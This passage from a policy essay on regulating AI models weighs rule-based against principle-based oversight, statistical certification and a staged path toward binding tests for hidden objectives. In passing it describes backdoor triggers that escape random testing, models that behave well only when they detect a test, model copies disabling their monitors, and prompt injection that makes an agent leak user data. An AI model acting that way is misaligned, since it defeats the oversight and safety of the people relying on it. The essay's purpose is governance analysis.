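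Coglianese and Crum's position leaves room for an internal-property requirement. They accept fixed rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis-line details when a user asks how to self-harm. They also expect AI-assisted brakes to pass the same test as any other brakes. A ban on hidden objectives could be another such rule, if companies still had to look for problems the ban did not cover.

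### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators would closely supervise how developers applied them, perhaps by working in the developers' offices, and the requirements would become more specific as knowledge improved. This advice depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues say a more rule-based approach might be better if any of them proved wrong.

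| Assumption | Would reliable measurement of internals change it? |
|---|---|
| A. Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Partly: it would clarify the risk from hidden objectives, but not from new uses |
| B. Many safety practices are still new | Yes: a rule could name a validated test |
| C. Developers are best placed to improve safety practices | A little: outsiders with reference models could compete to build better tests |
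| D. Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | No |
| E. Regulators lack expertise and information | Partly: they would have their own readings, but would need staff who understood them |
| F. Regulators can judge companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Yes, for the measured property |
| G. Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty | No: this depends on their size and wealth |

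Assumption F would change the most. Judging a developer's safety case is easier today than writing a good rule about hidden objectives, because nobody knows what test to put in the rule. With a validated test, an official could compare its result with a limit, which takes much less expertise than finding the weak step in a long argument.

Assumption D is harder to use because Schuett and colleagues are unsure whether it favours principles or rules, since a company that would interpret a principle loosely might also game a rule. Better instruments do not resolve this uncertainty, although tests the developer has not seen would make gaming harder.

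Regulation does not always become more specific with time. Schuett and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulation began with concrete rules and later moved towards principles. Fixed requirements can also be expensive. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites an estimate that nuclear-grade quality control accounts for 23% of a nuclear plant's concrete costs and 41% of its steel costs. An AI regulator should therefore be able to withdraw a requirement that costs more than it is worth.

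### Can a safety case contain a fixed standard?

Feakins and colleagues object to a suggestion by Clymer and others that regulators could turn the arguments in AI safety cases into hard standards. A hard standard stays the same until somebody revises it, whereas a safety case should change with the system and its setting. Regulators adopted safety cases to set a goal and let each company argue for its own way of reaching it. Requiring every developer to copy the same argument would defeat that purpose.

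Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI safety cases that rely on finding nothing wrong just before release. They argue that aerospace systems are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and that testing what happens when a bird hits a propeller is only one step among many. A developer could make the same mistake with an internal-property certificate by training a model carelessly and relying on the inspector to catch any fault.

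A defender of hard standards could reply that a regulator cannot easily compare developers who each argue differently, and that a standard argument would make a missing step obvious.

Much of this disagreement disappears if the standard applies to a measurement rather than the whole argument. A chemical plant's safety case can cite X-rays of its welds, checked against a fixed limit on cracks, and the operator can still change the rest of the argument. Britain's offshore regime after Piper Alpha also combined safety cases with minimum standards. An AI developer could cite a certificate as evidence for one claim, such as "the model will not sabotage its monitor", and argue separately that the monitor works. The regulator would still have to check that the certificate supports the claim, because reviewers can approve a safety case without reading the evidence, as they did with the Nimrod aircraft.

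### Certifying behaviour without looking inside

Regulators might not need to measure a model's internals if they could certify its behaviour statistically. *Bounding the Black Box* proposes doing so in two stages. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must stay within it. Software then estimates the system's failure rate from a sample of inputs.

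Take a network that recognises pedestrians. The software starts with one photograph and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the network fails when a score exceeds c, then

P(failure) = 1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)

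where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose that μ is 0.20, σ is 0.06 and c is 0.50. The failure point is then five standard deviations above the mean, and the formula gives a failure probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. A sample of 1,000 copies would almost certainly contain no failures, so this estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

The software checks whether the scores look normally distributed and rescales them if they do not. When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check even after rescaling. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that the estimates were still close to the exact answers in two comparisons (94.44% against 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%). But close agreement at values near 94% is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for failures that happen once in a million inputs,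 because those depend on the far end of the curve.

The paper acknowledges that the method cannot support a formal certificate when the scores are not normally distributed. It suggests narrowing the conditions until the scores are, for instance by replacing words with similar words instead of adding typing errors. That might make the statistics valid, but the certificate would not cover the typing errors that real users make.

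To cover more than one photograph, the software averages the results from n randomly chosen photographs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the number it needs:

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

Here t is the margin of error, and α is the accepted chance that the true rate exceeds the estimate by more than t. With α at 1% and a margin of half a percentage point, n is about 92,000, which is feasible. The paper's example is an emergency braking system with a δ of one in a billion. The margin would have to be smaller than that, so the formula requires more than 2 × 10¹⁸ photographs, which would take over 70,000 years to test at a million a second.

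The method could therefore work for fairly common errors in a system with a narrow purpose. It does not cover deliberate attacks, and random changes to a prompt would almost never produce the secret phrase that triggers a backdoor. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could also pass. For these faults, a regulator would still want to measure the model's internal properties.

The two-stage design would be useful for those measurements too. Before anyone tests the system, the authority would have to state publicly how much failure it accepts. The limit of 0.001 in the illustrative clause on test-dependent safety is such a decision, and a laboratory should not make it for the public.

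### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover companies instead of particular models. Their illustrative threshold is spending of more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They write that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se", and think AI is more like banking than medicines. A drugmaker's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight.

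One of their objections applies to the illustrative clause, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and those trained on such models' outputs. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was probably well below that figure, yet it outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding. The clause could close this gap by covering every model that a large developer connects to tools, regardless of the computing power used to train it.

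They also warn that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous properties if finding one brought a model under regulation. This is a strong objection to a rule triggered by the developer's own discovery. It is weaker if an outside laboratory tests all of a large developer's models, since the developer then gains nothing by not knowing. The developer might still cut its research into new detection methods, because the regulator could later adopt them.

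Ball and Ramakrishnan want requirements on model properties to be part of a wider set of duties for the company. In 2025 they thought dangerous properties were still too "murky and contested" to determine whom the law covers, and better measurements would reduce that difficulty.

Their approach also has a gap, which they acknowledge. If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a spending threshold would miss many of the companies that build them. A laboratory could test a small company's model in the same way as a large one's, if the regulator had the power to require it.

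### Harms that a sound model can still take part in

Even if a perfect test showed that a model had no hidden objective, the model could still contribute to serious harm in several ways.

Coglianese and Crum compare a model to a dog and distinguish three situations: the owner trained it to bite, the owner trained it badly, or the dog refuses to obey. A test for hidden objectives would help with disobedience and some bad training, but not with misuse, where a company or customer uses an obedient model to do harm. The usual defences against misuse are to restrict who can use the model, monitor its use and be ready to withdraw it quickly.

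*Theft.* A certificate does not protect a model's weights from being stolen, and a thief could retrain the model until it lost its certified properties. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a foreign government that steals a developer's poorly guarded training method and uses it to build powerful models of its own, a case that involves no inspected model. They also describe an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems. Only good security and careful vetting of staff would address these dangers.

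Faulty tools and software can cause harm even when the model is sound. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users could temporarily see other people's chat histories, which Schuett and colleagues treat as an ordinary software vulnerability, not one specific to AI models. Somebody can also trick a sound model into doing harm, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that make an AI agent reveal its user's private data. The agent has no bad objective, but its developer should have limited what it could reveal.

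Mistakes and poor supervision can cause harm even when a system has no hidden objective. In 2018, for example, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Coglianese and Crum report that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was or whether their paths would cross. The person supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night.

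*Interaction among models.* Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One can carry out long, complicated tasks but lacks secret knowledge about biological weapons. The other has some of that knowledge but is much less capable. Each might pass an inspection that took account of its abilities, but the two could be dangerous together.

Running many copies of one model can also create a risk that is easy to miss, so the developer has to analyse the whole system. Suppose the limit permits a flaw that adds a 0.1% chance that a copy will disable a monitor when it has the opportunity. If 100 copies each have one opportunity and act independently, the chance that at least one does so because of the flaw is about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If they all receive the same input and respond identically, the chance falls to 0.1%, but all 100 would disable their monitors at once. This simultaneous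 failure might be much worse if the developer relies on some copies to stop the others.

Some of these harms also suit fixed rules. The EU Code of Practice already specifically requires encryption of unreleased weights, and a regulator could limit what an agent may do without a person's approval. Finding combinations that nobody has written a rule for is harder and still requires risk management.

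### When should a requirement take effect?

In his April 2025 essay on interpretability, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that it was too early to require companies to examine their models' internals, because the methods were so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before releasing a model, so that they could learn from one another and the public could see which companies were more responsible.

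Amodei runs a company that such a law would bind, so he has an interest in the answer. His argument is still good in the case of hidden objectives, because no current method finds them reliably. But disclosure alone might never produce a common test, since each company could keep reporting the method that suited its own models.

Legislators sometimes set a requirement before anyone knows how to meet it, hoping to force companies to invent the technology. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Carmakers protested that they could not meet the deadlines, and the government postponed them several times. But most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and the full hydrocarbon limit applied from the 1980 model year. Congress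 weakened the final limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

In 1970, engineers could already measure exhaust gases but had not built a clean enough car. There is no such measurement for hidden objectives. If a law required models to have no hidden objectives by 2030, nobody could tell which developers had complied, and some might satisfy the law with a test that finds very little.

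A law could instead force the development of the instrument. It could require large developers to reach a stated score by a stated date in a blind trial where they must identify the flawed models in a regulator's collection. Wasil and colleagues' proposed test for deception has this form, and a regulator with suitable models could score it. A good score would still not prove that the instrument finds flaws that arise naturally.

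Another option is to pass the law now and delay its effect until a suitable test exists. O’Keefe and Frazier, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate about how strictly to regulate AI, propose this for rules that AI itself could make cheap to follow. Their sample law restricts the export of models that would help a novice make a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met these conditions:

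- it wrongly flags at most 1% of models that the law does not cover
- it misses at most 1% of models that the law does cover
- it costs at most $10,000 per model and is available to every affected company on fair terms
- it produces a summary that a person can easily review

A ban on hidden objectives could have a similar clause, but the law should also specify a trial to show that a test meets the error rates. The sample law leaves that judgment to the Secretary, so the ban might start based on a seller's claims. By the calculation used earlier for reference models, the trial would need at least 299 flawed models and 299 sound ones, with no mistakes, to show both rates with 95% confidence.

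O'Keefe and Frazier expect such a clause to encourage companies to build the test, because companies would know that a market was coming. They also admit that the law could take effect too late if the danger arrived before the test. A further problem for hidden objectives is that many of the people best able to build the test work for the developers, which might prefer that the ban never take effect.

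A deadline with a fallback would reduce this problem. If no test had qualified by a certain date, large developers would face tighter limits on what their models could do, like those suggested earlier for uninspected models. Developers would then have a reason to build the test, because passing it would free them from those limits.

### From disclosure to a binding limit

These ideas could form a path with three stages, on which each property would move at its own pace. The numbers below are illustrative.

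Disclosure could start now. Large developers would report at fixed intervals which internal properties they looked for, what methods they used, and what they found, including failures. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a similar timetable for reporting dangerous capabilities, plus an extra report when a company makes a major decision. Such a timetable avoids arguments about whether an updated model counts as a new one. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may find ways to score well on disclosed tests without doing as much about the underlying problem. The regulator should therefore use the disclosure stage to gather reference models and run its own blind trials.

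A method would be ready for common use when two laboratories that did not invent it could repeat its results on models from several developers. Moderate accuracy would be enough at this stage, because a bad reading would not block a release. For example, it might be enough for the method to catch all of 14 independent flaws and clear all of 59 models that researchers had good reason to think sound. Some of the flawed models should have been trained to conceal their flaws, because current methods do worst on such models.

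The second stage would require every large developer to have its models tested with the common method. The regulator would choose the laboratories and publish the results. A developer could still release a model with a bad reading if its other safeguards were strong enough, but it would have to explain the reading in its safety case. After a few years, the regulator would know how often models failed and how much laboratories disagreed. It could also check whether models with bad readings had behaved worse in situations nobody had tested.

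A binding limit would need much stronger evidence:

- The method has caught all of at least 59 independent flaws and cleared all of at least 299 models thought to be sound.
- Bad readings have predicted harmful behaviour, and suppressing the measured property has reduced it.
- The method has stayed accurate while developers had a reason to pass, with no growing share of passing models failing a second method that the regulator kept secret.
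- Enough accredited laboratories exist to test new models without long delays.

Once these conditions were met, a model that failed could not go on sale, and a pass would replace the part of the developer's risk assessment that covered the same property. The rest of the safety case would stay.

A limit on listed hazardous knowledge could probably reach this stage first, because inspectors can measure how much retraining restores the knowledge. Requirements on hidden objectives would start with disclosure and might stay there for years. If dangerous models appeared in the meantime, the regulator would have to rely on restrictions such as tool limits, and should not pretend that an unproven test had made the models safe.

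A property should also be able to move back a stage. New kinds of model could make a good method unreliable, and companies that had invested in passing it would probably want to keep it. The law could therefore return a property to the second stage automatically if its method failed a yearly trial on new reference models. Developers would then have to defend their models with other evidence until a better method was ready.
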